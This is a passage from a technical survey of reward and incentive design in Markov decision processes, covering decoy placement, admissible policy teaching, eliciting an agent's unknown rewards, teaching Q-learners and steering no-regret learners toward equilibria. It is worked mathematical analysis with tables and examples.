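Even this improved bound is conservative. For example, suppose an agent chooses forever between two actions in a single state, and the wanted action earns it 0.05 more each time. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the other action loses the agent 0.5 in total, so D = 0.5. If the designer gets 1 for each wanted action, the designer's share of the optimum is the probability that the agent chooses that action.

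| Temperature | Published bound | Bound without the factor of 2 | Actual share in the one-state example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 86% | 99% |
| 0.05 | none | 31% | 73% |

Wu and colleagues also treat a variant in which the agent values the entropy of the whole occupancy measure. Their bound for this variant, which replaces log|A| with the absolute value of log(|S||A|(1 − γ)), is wrong. For five states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, |S||A|(1 − γ) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the bound guarantees the full optimum at every temperature. But an agent at a high enough temperature hardly responds to bonuses. Replacing 2 · |log(|S||A|(1 − γ))| with log(|S||A|) corrects the bound.

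### Tests against a softmax attacker

Wu and colleagues tested their decoy placements against softmax attackers at five temperatures. The table gives the defender's payoff at four of them for the basic and margin designs. The predicted payoffs against a perfect optimiser were 0.433, 0.495 and 0.655, in the order of the table.

| Problem and design | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 | τ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
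| 36-cell grid, basic | 0.0009 | 0.335 | 0.324 | 0.414 |
| 36-cell grid, margin | 0.0013 | 0.429 | 0.433 | 0.433 |
| 100-cell grid, basic | 0.0002 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 100-cell grid, margin | 0.0012 | 0.489 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| attack graph, basic | 0.407 | 0.446 | 0.446 | 0.500 |
| attack graph, margin | 0.583 | 0.655 | 0.655 | 0.655 |

At temperatures τ of 0.01 and below, the margin design gives at least 98% of the predicted payoff. On the attack graph, the basic design gives only about two thirds of it at τ = 0.01 and about three quarters at a temperature a thousand times lower.

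They also calculated what a defender could get by designing for a known temperature. At τ = 0.01, knowing the temperature adds nothing, to three decimal places, on the 100-cell grid or the attack graph. At τ = 0.1, it raises the defender's result from 0.583 to 0.620 on the attack graph and from 0.001 to 0.194 on the 100-cell grid. On the 36-cell grid, even the informed defender gets only 0.0013.

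These near-zero payoffs probably arise because the model rewards the attacker for acting randomly, an explanation Wu and colleagues do not discuss. With four actions and τ = 0.1, the entropy term adds up to 0.14 for each random step. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, wandering forever is worth up to 2.8. The attack ends when the attacker reaches a decoy, and on both grids the margin design makes no decoy worth more than about 2.2. The attacker would then do better to avoid the decoys and keep wandering. A careless human attacker has no such motive, so the results at τ = 0.1 are weak evidence about how the designs would perform against people.

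### Keeping the agent away from forbidden actions

Sometimes the designer only wants to rule out certain actions, rather than make the agent follow one particular policy. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) require every near-optimal deterministic policy to avoid forbidden actions in all the states it visits. The agent may follow any policy whose score is within ε of the best, where the score is the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ.

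The designer can raise or lower any reward and has no budget cap. The Euclidean norm measures the size of the changes, as it did for envy-free teaching. The designer minimises this norm minus λ times the agent's score under the original rewards, where λ sets the weight on performance. If several policies are near-optimal, the designer assumes the agent follows the one with the lowest score under the original rewards.

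The problem is easy if actions do not affect where the agent goes next. Suppose the agent has only one state, where a permitted action earns 1 and a forbidden one earns 3. With ε = 0.1, the permitted action must lead by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this raises the permitted action's reward by 1.05 and lowers the forbidden one's by 1.05, with a norm of about 1.48. If there are other states and the agent spends only a tenth of its discounted time in this one, choosing the forbidden action here lowers its score by only a tenth as much. The permitted action must then lead by 1, and the norm rises to 2.12. Protection against near-optimal responses therefore requires the largest reward changes in states the agent rarely visits.

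Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, even approximating the smallest change is NP-hard for any approximation factor of the form √((|S||A|)^(1−p)), with p between 0 and 1. For small p, this factor is close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs, or about 100 for a process with 10,000 pairs. The knapsack reductions described earlier still allow approximation by rounding, but this one does not.

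The proof starts from the exact cover problem, in which we are given 3k elements and a collection of three-element sets, and must decide whether k of the sets cover every element. The process has a state for each element and each set. In an element's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to the state of any set that contains the element. Moving beats the forbidden action by enough only if the designer raises the reward in one of these set states by about 1.

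One additional state limits how many set rewards the designer can raise. Its forbidden action leads to a randomly chosen set state, so this action becomes too attractive if the increases add up to much more than k. If an exact cover exists, the designer raises k rewards by 1, and the total change has a norm of √k. If none exists, the designer also has to change rewards outside the set states. Banihashem and colleagues include many copies of the element states and the additional state so that these changes have a large norm.

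### A local search for a cheap permitted policy

Because the full problem is so hard, Banihashem and colleagues replace it with a surrogate. The designer picks a single permitted policy and changes the rewards so that every near-optimal policy takes the same actions as the chosen policy in the states that policy visits. Any solution to the surrogate also satisfies the original requirement, and its objective is at most ε · √(|S||A|)/μ_min above the optimum, where μ_min is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state.

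This guarantee can be very loose. With 100 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, the gap could be as large as 100. The surrogate is also just as hard to approximate as the original problem, but it lets the designer search over policies, because the cost of enforcing one given policy is easy to approximate. Their algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, works as follows:

1. Start with the permitted policy that has the highest original score, and estimate the cost of enforcing it.
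2. Go through the states this policy visits, beginning with those where its action loses the agent the most compared with the agent's best policy.
3. In each state, forbid the current action temporarily, find the best policy that remains and estimate its enforcement cost.
4. As soon as one of these policies improves the objective, adopt it, make the new restriction permanent and return to step 2. Stop if none of them does.

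The search always ends because every improvement rules out at least one policy. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but it may not be optimal.

The tests used three small navigation problems with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In the first, the agent has to stay away from the edge of a cliff. In the second, it must not take an action that leads to the most valuable of three goals, because someone could hack that action. In the third, the rewards favour walking on grass that the designer wants to preserve. The table gives the objective value, and lower is better.

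| Policy the designer enforces | Cliff | Hacked action | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best permitted policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| Policy with the smallest worst single-state loss | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Result of the local search | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

In the cliff problem, the local search keeps the best permitted policy, which takes a longer path to the goal. The policy in the second row moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it, which keeps it off the cliff but earns nothing. In the other two problems, the local search gives up some performance to lower the enforcement cost. It sends the agent to the goal worth 5 instead of the one worth 10 in the hacking problem, and to a goal with a lower total reward in the grass problem.

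The local search did at least as well as both alternatives throughout, but they are weak baselines because neither accounts for the trade-off between enforcement cost and performance. Banihashem and colleagues do not report the optimum for these problems, and the method requires a table of all states and actions. A designer who can only add bonuses could not use the method's reductions in reward, and the enforcement cost can be higher without them.

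### What a wrong model costs, and what caution costs

The informed defender's gains in the decoy tests depend on the softmax model being right. In the four-path example, if the designer assumes that the agent plans ahead, the designer can put a bonus of 2.5 on "right" in s₂ and expect to get 5. But a myopic agent stays on the default path, and the designer gets 2. Estimating a temperature more precisely does not help with such an agent, because its mistake is not random.

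Guarding against δ-optimal responses covers myopia, hyperbolic discounting and random error, as long as the agent loses no more than δ by its mistake. The myopic agent loses 0.5 compared with the path to s₅, so a designer who had guarded against δ = 0.5 would have noticed that a bonus of 2.5 was not quite enough. A slightly larger bonus in s₂ would meet this requirement but still not change the myopic agent's choice, because its loss would then exceed δ. Moving part of the bonus to "right" in s₀ uses no more of the budget and works for both kinds of agent.

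Systematic biases can reduce an agent's reward by far more than this. The myopic agent in the gridworld of *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* goes straight to a nearby reward instead of the largest one. If δ is large enough to cover such a mistake, the default may be the only policy the designer can induce within the budget.

A designer with some data on the agent can use a model to choose δ. For a softmax agent with an estimated temperature of at most 0.01, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0.07 is enough. The linear program for the worst near-optimal response, described earlier as a check on the solver, then gives the payoff each candidate design guarantees. Simulating a myopic agent on the same candidates is also worthwhile, since it takes only one comparison of immediate rewards in each state.

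## Agents whose own rewards are unknown

Every method so far requires knowing the agent's own reward function, because a bonus has to make up exactly what the agent loses by changing its behavior. Parents may not know how much their child enjoys the park, and a firm may not know what a purchase is worth to a customer. But they can watch what the child or customer does, offer some bonuses and watch again.

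### What the default policy reveals

If the agent's rewards depend only on the state, its reward vector R and default policy satisfy the inverse reinforcement learning inequalities given earlier. Many other reward vectors satisfy them too, including 10R and R with the same constant added in every state. Adding the constant is harmless because it changes no comparison between policies, but the scale determines how large a bonus is needed to induce a new policy. If we multiply all the agent's rewards in the four-path example by 10, its default path stays the same, but the path to s₃ needs a bonus of 10 instead of 1. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer who gets a five-dollar discount, which has the right sign but is far too small to matter.

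Bonuses provide the missing unit of measurement. If the agent responds to bonuses b with policy π′, the same inequalities hold for π′ and R + b:

(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹ (R + b) ≥ 0 for every action a

Because b is known, this test can distinguish R from 10R. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) makes a similar point about agents that are still learning. In general, a principal cannot work out what they value just by watching them, but can do so by also paying them. Another option is to change the transition probabilities. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a result that, under certain conditions, an agent's behaviour under different transition probabilities reveals its rewards up to a constant.

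Zhang and Parkes reject asking the agent about its rewards directly, because people find it hard to put a number on a single state or to rank policies they have never considered. An agent that the designer cannot command also has little reason to answer such questions.

### Guess, offer, observe and cut

Zhang and Parkes call their method active indirect elicitation. It is active because the designer creates new evidence by changing the bonuses, and indirect because the evidence is behaviour rather than answers. It works as follows:

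1. Observe the agent's default policy and write down its inequalities. Record the policy's value to the designer as the best so far.
2. Guess a reward function that satisfies every inequality so far. The guess must come with bonuses, within the budget, that would make such an agent strictly prefer a policy worth at least κ more to the designer than the best so far. Here κ is a small number fixed in advance.
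3. If no such guess exists, stop and keep the bonuses that produced the best value.
4. Otherwise, post the bonuses and observe the agent's new policy.
5. If the new policy is worth more than the best so far, record its value and the bonuses.
6. Add the inequalities for the new policy and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses the 2008 mixed-integer program with the agent's rewards as additional unknowns. If the agent does not respond as predicted, the new inequalities rule out the guessed rewards. If it does, the guess may be right, but from then on the designer looks only for a better result.

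The published algorithm omits a check in step 5. The bonuses satisfy the cap on expected payout for the policy the designer predicted, but the agent may follow another one. For example, it may stay forever in a state the designer expected it to pass through once, and collect the bonus there repeatedly. The designer should therefore record a design only if its payout under the observed policy is within the cap. This check is unnecessary with a posted budget.

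### Two rounds with one unknown gap

The following example is not from the papers. In each round, an agent with one state either rests or works. It values resting more than working by a gap of 2, which the designer doesn't know. The designer has a budget of 3 per round and gets 1 when the agent works. A bonus must exceed the guessed gap by ε = 0.2, so the budget covers a gap of at most 2.8. The agent rests without a bonus, so the gap is at least 0.

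| Round | Gaps still worth considering | Guess | Bonus on "work" | Response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | rests | the gap is at least 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | works | the gap is at most 2.4 |

After the second round the designer gets 1, the maximum possible, so the search stops, even though the designer still knows only that the gap is between 1.6 and 2.4. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) likewise notes that reducing the principal's costs may not require full knowledge of the agent's rewards.

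The extra 0.2 ensures that a refusal rules out the designer's guess and every gap up to 0.2 above it. If the designer had offered exactly 1.4 in the first round, an agent with a gap of 1.4 would have been indifferent and might have rested anyway. The refusal would not have ruled out 1.4, so the designer could have repeated that guess forever. With the extra 0.2, even a designer who always guesses the smallest remaining gap needs at most 15 rounds.

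*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses a similar precaution to find the gap between an action and the agent's best action. It tests two payment levels, one slightly below the midpoint of the remaining range and one slightly above, so that at least one is a safe distance from the true gap.

If the gap were 5, the designer would learn only that it is at least 3. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023), which studies a repeated one-state problem, therefore assumes that the available incentives cover the whole range of the agent's expected rewards.

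The designer had only one action to reward and could have offered the full 3 at once. Learning matters more when several bonuses share a budget. In the three-gadget instance, for example, a designer who splits a budget of 1 equally puts 0.33 on each gadget and gets nothing.

### Why the search ends

In a process with many states, a wrong guess rules out a small box of reward functions around it. The bonuses would have made the predicted policy better than any alternative action by at least ε. Suppose the true rewards differed from the guess by less than

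δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

in every state. The value of each state would then differ by less than δ/(1 − γ), and the comparison between two actions by less than ε. The agent would have followed the predicted policy, so a different response rules out the whole box.

If every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, only finitely many wrong guesses are possible. Every correct prediction raises the designer's best value by at least κ, and this can also happen only finitely often. Zhang and Parkes conclude that the search ends with a design whose value is at least that of the best ε-strict design minus κ.

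This argument proves that the search ends, but its bound on the number of wrong guesses is too large to be useful. With 16 states, rewards between −4 and 4, γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, each box extends only about 0.002 in each direction, and the bound is about 10⁵⁷.

### The walking-home experiment

Zhang and Parkes tested the method on their model of a child walking home from school. In two of the three kinds of instance, they drew the child's reward between 0.5 and 1.5 for the park and between 1 and 2 for home. The parents' rewards were between −1.5 and −0.5 for the park and between 2 and 4 for home. The budget was usually enough to bring the child home after a stop at the park, but rarely enough to bring it straight home. The third kind of instance had random rewards in every state.

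They compared four ways of choosing the next guess and its bonuses. The designer could choose the guess that satisfies the existing inequalities with the most slack, or the one that would give the designer the highest value. With either guess, the designer could then choose the bonuses that induce the target policy most strictly, or skip this step.

Combining the most slack with the strictest bonuses worked best. This combination places the guess deep inside the remaining set and rules out a large region around it if the prediction fails. Since multiplying all the rewards by 10 also multiplies the slack by 10, the program penalizes large rewards.

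This heuristic needed fewer than 7 rounds on average for every problem size, up to 16 states. Guessing the most valuable reward function also worked well when combined with the strictest bonuses, but did poorly on small instances without them. All four heuristics averaged under 15 rounds on larger instances.

Each average covers only 10 instances. Zhang and Parkes also stopped every run at 50 rounds, so the averages for the weaker heuristics may be too low. The simulated child satisfied every assumption of the method. With a real child, each round would have to last long enough for the child to settle into a new routine, so even seven rounds could take months.

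### A fixed target and the general framework

The search is easier if the designer wants one particular policy. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes replace the mixed-integer program with a linear program for this case. The designer stops as soon as the agent follows the target policy, or reports failure if no bonuses within the budget could induce that policy under any reward function not yet ruled out.

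The remaining reward functions then form a convex set, so the designer can guess its centre of mass. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any cut that removes the centre removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. In the 16-state case above, about 290 cuts reduce the volume from the full range of rewards to that of a box with sides of length δ. Computing the centre exactly is very hard, but averaging randomly sampled points works almost as well. A slack heuristic takes less computation. In a simulated advertising network, where an advertiser wants a publisher to arrange the links on a website in a certain way, the heuristic needed about 10 rounds on average for processes with up to 100 states.

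The stated bound on the number of rounds has a gap, because a long, very thin set can have a tiny volume and still contain many different guesses. The general framework of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by placing each cut slightly further out, so that a small box around the true rewards is never removed. Once the remaining volume is smaller than that of the box, the designer knows that it cannot reach its target value, at least with the required safety distance.

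The framework also covers unknown features of the agent other than its rewards. It sets target values by binary search instead of raising the target by κ each time. The designer picks a value halfway between the known limits and runs the elicitation until it reaches that value or rules it out. With values between 0 and 10 and κ = 0.01, raising the target step by step could take 1,000 improvements, while binary search needs about 10 targets.

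Fast convergence still requires the set of candidates to be convex. This condition generally fails when the designer looks for the best policy rather than a given one, because the reward functions that allow any of several good policies need not form a convex set.

If the designer has a short list of possible reward functions, it can choose bonuses that distinguish between them. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) does this with one public bonus function in an MDP and weighs the information gained against the cost of the bonuses. In the one-state example, suppose the gap is either 1 or 2. A bonus of 1.5 reveals which it is, while a bonus of 0.5 or 2.5 reveals nothing because the agent would respond the same way whichever gap is correct.

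### Hidden actions, drifting rewards and mistakes

The method assumes that the designer sees the agent's full policy, including what it would do in states it never visits. In practice, the designer sees only some paths the agent has taken. Zhang and Parkes suggest estimating the agent's rewards from these paths. In *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, Zhang and colleagues extend the fixed-target method to partial observations.

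The agent's rewards must also stay the same between rounds. Suppose the gap in the one-state example is 2 in the first round and then falls to 1. The designer has already ruled out every gap below 1.6, so it offers 2.4 and never finds out that a bonus slightly above 1 would now be enough. The designer can detect a change if the responses contradict each other, because then no reward function satisfies all the inequalities.

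Zhang and Parkes argue that small violations, such as slight drift or imperfect planning, do not cause major problems, but they do not test this. With their cuts, a single mistake by the agent can permanently rule out its true rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) instead looks for the rewards that make the observed behaviour most likely, so one odd response need not rule anything out. Its method chooses experiments to resolve only the uncertainty that affects the leader's decision. After K interactions, the leader's loss compared with the best strategy is at most of order 1/√K, up to logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes about four times as many interactions.

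### An agent that holds out for more

Active elicitation rewards an agent for refusing. In the one-state example, the designer raises the bonus after each refusal, offering 1.6, then 2.4, 2.8 and finally 3. Suppose the agent knows this and values each round at 90% of the one before. The table shows its total gain from working if the designer keeps the accepted bonus in place from then on.

| Bonus the agent accepts | Refusals before that | Total gain |
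|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3.0 | 3 | 7.3 |
| none | 4 | 0 |

An honest agent accepts the offer of 2.4, but a strategic one refuses twice more and gets the whole budget, and the designer loses two rounds of work. The strategic agent does not refuse a fourth time, because the designer would then give up.

Zhang and colleagues report that a sufficiently patient agent ends up behaving as desired if the designer cares only about reaching the target and the agent prefers any change to the current environment. The result does not limit how much the designer gives in bonuses along the way.

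A designer who also cares about the losses along the way does worse. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a designer who estimates a single private number, the agent's type, from noisy observations of its actions. The agent may deviate from its immediate best response to mislead the designer, but the expected sum of its squared deviations, suitably scaled, is at most C. They measure the designer's regret, which is its total loss over T rounds compared with knowing the type from the start. The lowest regret the designer can guarantee grows in proportion to

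max{ log T, min{C, T} }

Without manipulation, the average loss per round shrinks to zero, but it does not if C grows in proportion to T. The proof shows that if the designer could reliably tell two similar types apart, an agent of one type could copy the other to get the treatment it prefers. The designer therefore cannot have low regret for both types.

Manipulation can help a designer whose estimates are biased. In one example, the designer's rule estimates the type at 46% of its true value, and the agent pushes the estimate up for its own benefit. The benefit to the designer is small. According to the published formula, a manipulation budget of 0.0003 per round lowers the designer's regret by about 0.3%, while a budget of 0.01 raises it by about 6%. A better estimation rule would avoid the bias.

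The designer can do better if the agent is impatient. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies an agent that discounts future rewards, has private information that changes from round to round and takes actions the designer cannot see. The method delays the effect of the agent's behaviour on future offers, so the agent has little reason to mislead the designer. Regret over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average loss per round over 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of that over 100.

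In the one-state example, an agent that falsely refuses the bonus of 2.4 loses 0.4 now and can gain at most 0.6 per round later. If the refusal affects offers only after 26 rounds, the later gain is worth less than 0.4 today. The delay has no such effect on an agent that values all rounds equally over a long enough horizon.

Imitating another agent can also have a drawback, because the imitator has to act against its own preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) weighs this drawback against the larger incentives that imitation can bring. In its model, agents choose between a sustainable option and an alternative, and a regulator infers their preferences from their choices. The principal seems to need some assumption about the agent's behaviour. According to the literature review in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), earlier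 work shows that without one, the principal's regret necessarily grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Learning the rewards or choosing a safe design

Instead of learning the agent's rewards, the designer can look for one bonus function that works for every reward function still possible. For a fixed target policy, this is the same as Dufton and Larson's problem of offering the same bonuses to several agents, with one agent for each possible reward function. If linear inequalities describe the set of possible reward functions, a small linear program finds the strictest constraint for each state-action pair, and one more program finds the bonuses. The designer needs an upper limit on the agent's rewards, because otherwise no budget is large enough to guarantee a change from the default.

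A safe design can reduce the designer's payoff. Suppose a designer with a budget of 1 knows the bonus each gadget needs in the three-gadget instance only to within 0.1. Gadget 1 needs between 0.5 and 0.7, and each of the others needs between 0.4 and 0.6. Gadgets 2 and 3 together could need 1.2, which is more than the budget, so the best safe design puts 0.7 on gadget 1 and gives the designer a payoff of 0.27. If gadgets 2 and 3 in fact need 0.48 each, a trial with 0.5 on each raises the payoff to 0.40.

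If the trial fails in both gadgets, the designer loses 0.27 for one round. If it works, the designer gains 0.13 in that round and every later one. When both outcomes are equally likely, the trial is worthwhile if at least three rounds are left, including the trial. Two recent papers look for systematic ways to balance the loss from a failed trial against later gains. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between incentives that probe the agents' preferences and incentives that are best for the current estimate of those preferences. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) also switches between incentives, and its method's average loss compared with a fully informed designer shrinks to zero.

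If the agent acts only once, the designer cannot learn from its responses and has to rely on a safe design. The designer may also have to rely on one if a failed trial would do serious harm. A safe design also gives a strategic agent no reason to hold out, as long as the designer never revises it. In the one-state example, offering 3 from the start is more than the 2.4 an honest agent would accept, but a strategic agent would have done no work for three rounds and then received 3 anyway.

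The designer can also combine the two approaches by learning until one design is safe for every reward function that remains possible. In the one-state example, this happens after the second round, when the gap must lie between 1.6 and 2.4 and a bonus of 2.6 exceeds it by at least 0.2. The robust design of Wu and colleagues suits a designer who is already close to this point, because a positive reward margin covers a small set of reward functions around a single estimate.

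## Agents that are still learning

The elicitation methods let the designer learn about the agent over several rounds, but they assume that the agent itself has finished learning. An agent that is still learning must encounter a bonus before it can respond to it. Until then, it follows policies the designer does not want, and the bonuses it collects add up across episodes.

### A bonus the agent has not found

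Q-learning is a standard learning method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of what each action is worth. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max_{a′} Q(s′,a′))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Under the usual ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and explores a different one with probability ε.

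Suppose such an agent has learned the four-path process without bonuses, so its estimates are correct and it follows its default path. (This example is not from the papers.) Its learning rate is 0.5, and it explores with probability 0.1 at each step. The designer then adds a bonus of 2.5 on "right" in s₂. The path to s₅ is now worth 8.5 to the agent and the default path 8, so an agent that already knew these values would switch at once.

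The learner has to go right in both s₀ and s₂ to find the bonus, and by its current estimates both moves are mistakes. It makes both in 1% of episodes, so it needs 100 episodes on average to find the bonus. In 13% of runs, it has not found the bonus after 200 episodes.

Finding the bonus once is not enough to make the agent switch. It raises the estimate for "right" in s₂ from 2 to 3.25, which makes "right" the agent's preferred action there. But the estimate for "right" in s₀ is still 7, because the agent updated it before reaching the bonus. It usually takes four more visits for the s₀ estimate to pass 8, and the agent goes right in s₀ only once in ten episodes, so the switch takes about another 40 episodes.

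A much larger bonus would not solve the problem. Even with a bonus of 100, the agent needs 100 episodes on average to find it, and then only about 10 more to switch. Dividing the original bonus of 2.5 between the two steps works better, because the agent finds the first half after a single exploratory move.

| Design | Episodes until the agent prefers the path to s₅ | Designer's total loss until then |
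|---|---|---|
| 2.5 on "right" in s₂ | about 140 | about 380 |
| 1.25 on "right" in s₀ and 1.25 on "right" in s₂ | about 60 | about 140 |

The last column compares the designer's payoff with the 5 per episode that an agent that has finished learning would give. Even after the switch, continued exploration keeps the average payoff at about 4.5. The agent collects about 2 in bonuses per episode, so the designer pays out about 2,000 over 1,000 episodes, although the posted bonuses total only 2.5.

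### How many steps it takes to teach a Q-learner

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, calculate how many steps a designer needs to teach a Q-learner a given target policy. Their designer knows the agent's update rule, sees its current estimates and can set the reward at each step to any number, positive or negative. There is no budget, so the designer only has to minimize the number of steps. They consider four designers with different powers and give the worst-case number of steps for each.

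| What the designer controls | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| rewards, next states and the agent's actions | S |
| rewards and next states | S(A − 1) |
| rewards, and which of the possible next states occurs | of order S · A · H · (1/(1 − ε))^D |
| rewards only | of order S · A · H · (1/(p(1 − ε)))^D |

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode and p the smallest positive transition probability. D is the number of steps on the shortest path to the state that is hardest to reach. The factor A − 1 arises because the agent may at first rank the target action last, and the designer can correct the rank of only one action on each visit to a state.

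The exponential terms come from a process in which the agent must cross a chain of D states before it can learn anything at the far end. A single exploratory move sends it to a state where it must wait until the episode ends. If the designer controls only rewards, each step along the chain may succeed with probability only p(1 − ε). With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the agent needs about 54 attempts on average to cross a chain of 5 states and about 2,900 for a chain of 10.

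One teaching method uses temporary rewards to lead the agent to one state at a time and then teach it the target action there. It starts at the far ends of the process so that later routes do not pass through states where the agent has already learned the target action. The method is close to optimal in the worst case, but finding the fewest steps for a particular process is NP-hard.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues conclude that random exploration makes agents harder to teach, but this depends on whether the designer can penalise the agent. In the four-path example, a purely greedy agent never leaves its default path, so it would never find a bonus elsewhere. But one large penalty on "left" in s₀ and another on "left" in s₂ would redirect it within two episodes.

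Their teaching phase also ends once the agent has the target policy, and the policy then stays fixed. If the agent in the example kept exploring and learning after the penalties stopped, it would rediscover its true rewards and return to the default. The result therefore suits a training period followed by deployment better than an ongoing incentive scheme.

### Learners with bounded regret

The designer often does not know how the agent learns, but can make the weaker assumption that it is a no-regret learner. An agent's regret is the total reward it has lost by time T compared with following the best policy from the start. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

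Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study an outside party who changes the rewards or transition probabilities that an agent experiences while learning. They treat this as a security threat, but the same mathematics describes a designer with good intentions. The designer knows the original process but not the agent's algorithm. It keeps a modified process in place in which the target policy earns at least m more per step than any other deterministic policy. The expected share of steps on which the agent departs from the target is then at most

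μ · (expected regret + 2v) / (m · T)

Here v is the largest absolute value of any state under the target policy, and μ is the largest long-run share of time that any policy differing from the target in a single state spends in that state. If v is small enough to ignore, then with m = 0.1, μ = 0.5 and a regret of 100 after 10,000 steps, the agent departs from the target on at most about 5% of steps. If regret grows with √T, this limit falls to 0.5% after a million steps.

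The cost depends on which rewards the designer changes. Changing the reward for a target action incurs a cost every time the agent behaves as intended, so the average cost per step does not shrink. Changing only the rewards for other actions incurs a cost only when the agent deviates, so the average cost falls as deviations become less frequent. Rakhsha and colleagues confirmed this in simulations on processes with four and nine states. The average cost of the second approach kept falling for a no-regret learner, but levelled off for a Q-learner that never stopped exploring.

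Changing the rewards of non-target actions uses less of the budget, but a designer limited to bonuses cannot steer the agent this way, because a bonus on a non-target action makes the target less attractive. The designer has to put the bonuses on target actions and use up some of the budget each time the agent takes one.

As with a finished learner, the bonuses have to make up what the agent loses by leaving its default policy, except that a no-regret learner may fall short by as much as its regret. If the policies it follows earn it L less per episode than the default, before bonuses, the bonuses it collects must therefore average at least

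L − R(T)/T

where R(T) is its regret after T episodes. (This bound is not from the paper.) For the path to s₅, L is 2, so the average payment cannot fall below 2 in the long run. Average payments can shrink to zero only if the target is already as good for the agent as its default policy.

### Several learners and more than one equilibrium

This condition is less restrictive with several agents, because they can get stuck in behaviour that is worse for all of them. Dufton and Larson's agents cannot get stuck in this way, because they share an environment but do not affect one another. If these agents cannot all learn the same policy, the designer can maximise the total value of their policies or the value of the worst one. The mixed-integer program needs one copy of the planning constraints for each agent, so its size grows only linearly with the number of agents.

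Dufton and Larson also propose scoring each policy by how closely its long-run distribution over states matches the target's. The exact program for this soon becomes too large, so they used simulated annealing, a randomised search method. On grid worlds, it came within 0.01% of the optimum in time that grew linearly with the number of agents.

When agents affect one another, the target policies must form an equilibrium, meaning that each agent's policy is a best response to the others'. There may be several equilibria. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or gather. The table gives one player's payoff.

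| | The other player hunts | The other player gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 5 | 0 |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |

The game has two equilibria. Both players hunt in one, for a total payoff of 10, and both gather in the other, for a total of 4. Hunting is already a best response to hunting, so the test for a single agent would suggest that no bonus is necessary. But a player prefers to hunt only if the other hunts with a probability above two thirds. If both players start with a probability of hunting below two thirds and gradually shift towards whichever action is currently better for them, they end up gathering.

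The designer can eliminate the bad equilibrium by offering one player a standing bonus of 2.1 for hunting. That player is then better off hunting whatever the other does, and the other player learns to hunt as well. However, the designer pays 2.1 in every round. If it instead promises the 2.1 only for rounds in which that player hunts and the other gathers, hunting is still always better for that player, and once both hunt the designer pays nothing. (These calculations are not from the paper.)

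### Payments that shrink to zero

Conditional promises of this kind are the basis of Monderer and Tennenholtz's *k*-implementation, mentioned at the start. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to players who learn over T rounds. The designer wants the players to reach a particular equilibrium while its average payment shrinks to zero. It knows the game and an upper limit on each player's regret, but not how the players learn.

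In a game where each player makes one move and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the designer offers two payments:

- a payment of 1 to any player who follows the target when at least one other player does not
- a small payment α to any player who follows the target, whatever the others do

The first payment ensures that a player never loses by following the target, and the second makes following it strictly better. A larger α brings the players into line sooner but costs more once they comply. With n players and a regret of at most R(T) each, the best balance in the proof limits the average payment to each player to

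4 · √(n · R(T)/T)

The same limit applies to the distance between actual and intended play, measured on a scale from 0 to 2. If two players each have a regret of √T, the limit is about 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.057 after 100 million. The limit shrinks slowly, but the designer does not need to know anything about the players' behaviour beyond their regret.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that the total payment still has to grow with T, because no fixed budget is enough for every group of no-regret learners. Their proof uses players who stay in a bad equilibrium whenever the promised payments leave it an equilibrium. In any other round, some combination of moves must pay them more than one half, and they choose it. A total budget of B allows fewer than 2B such rounds, so the players' regret stays within the permitted limit even though they play the bad equilibrium in all the others.

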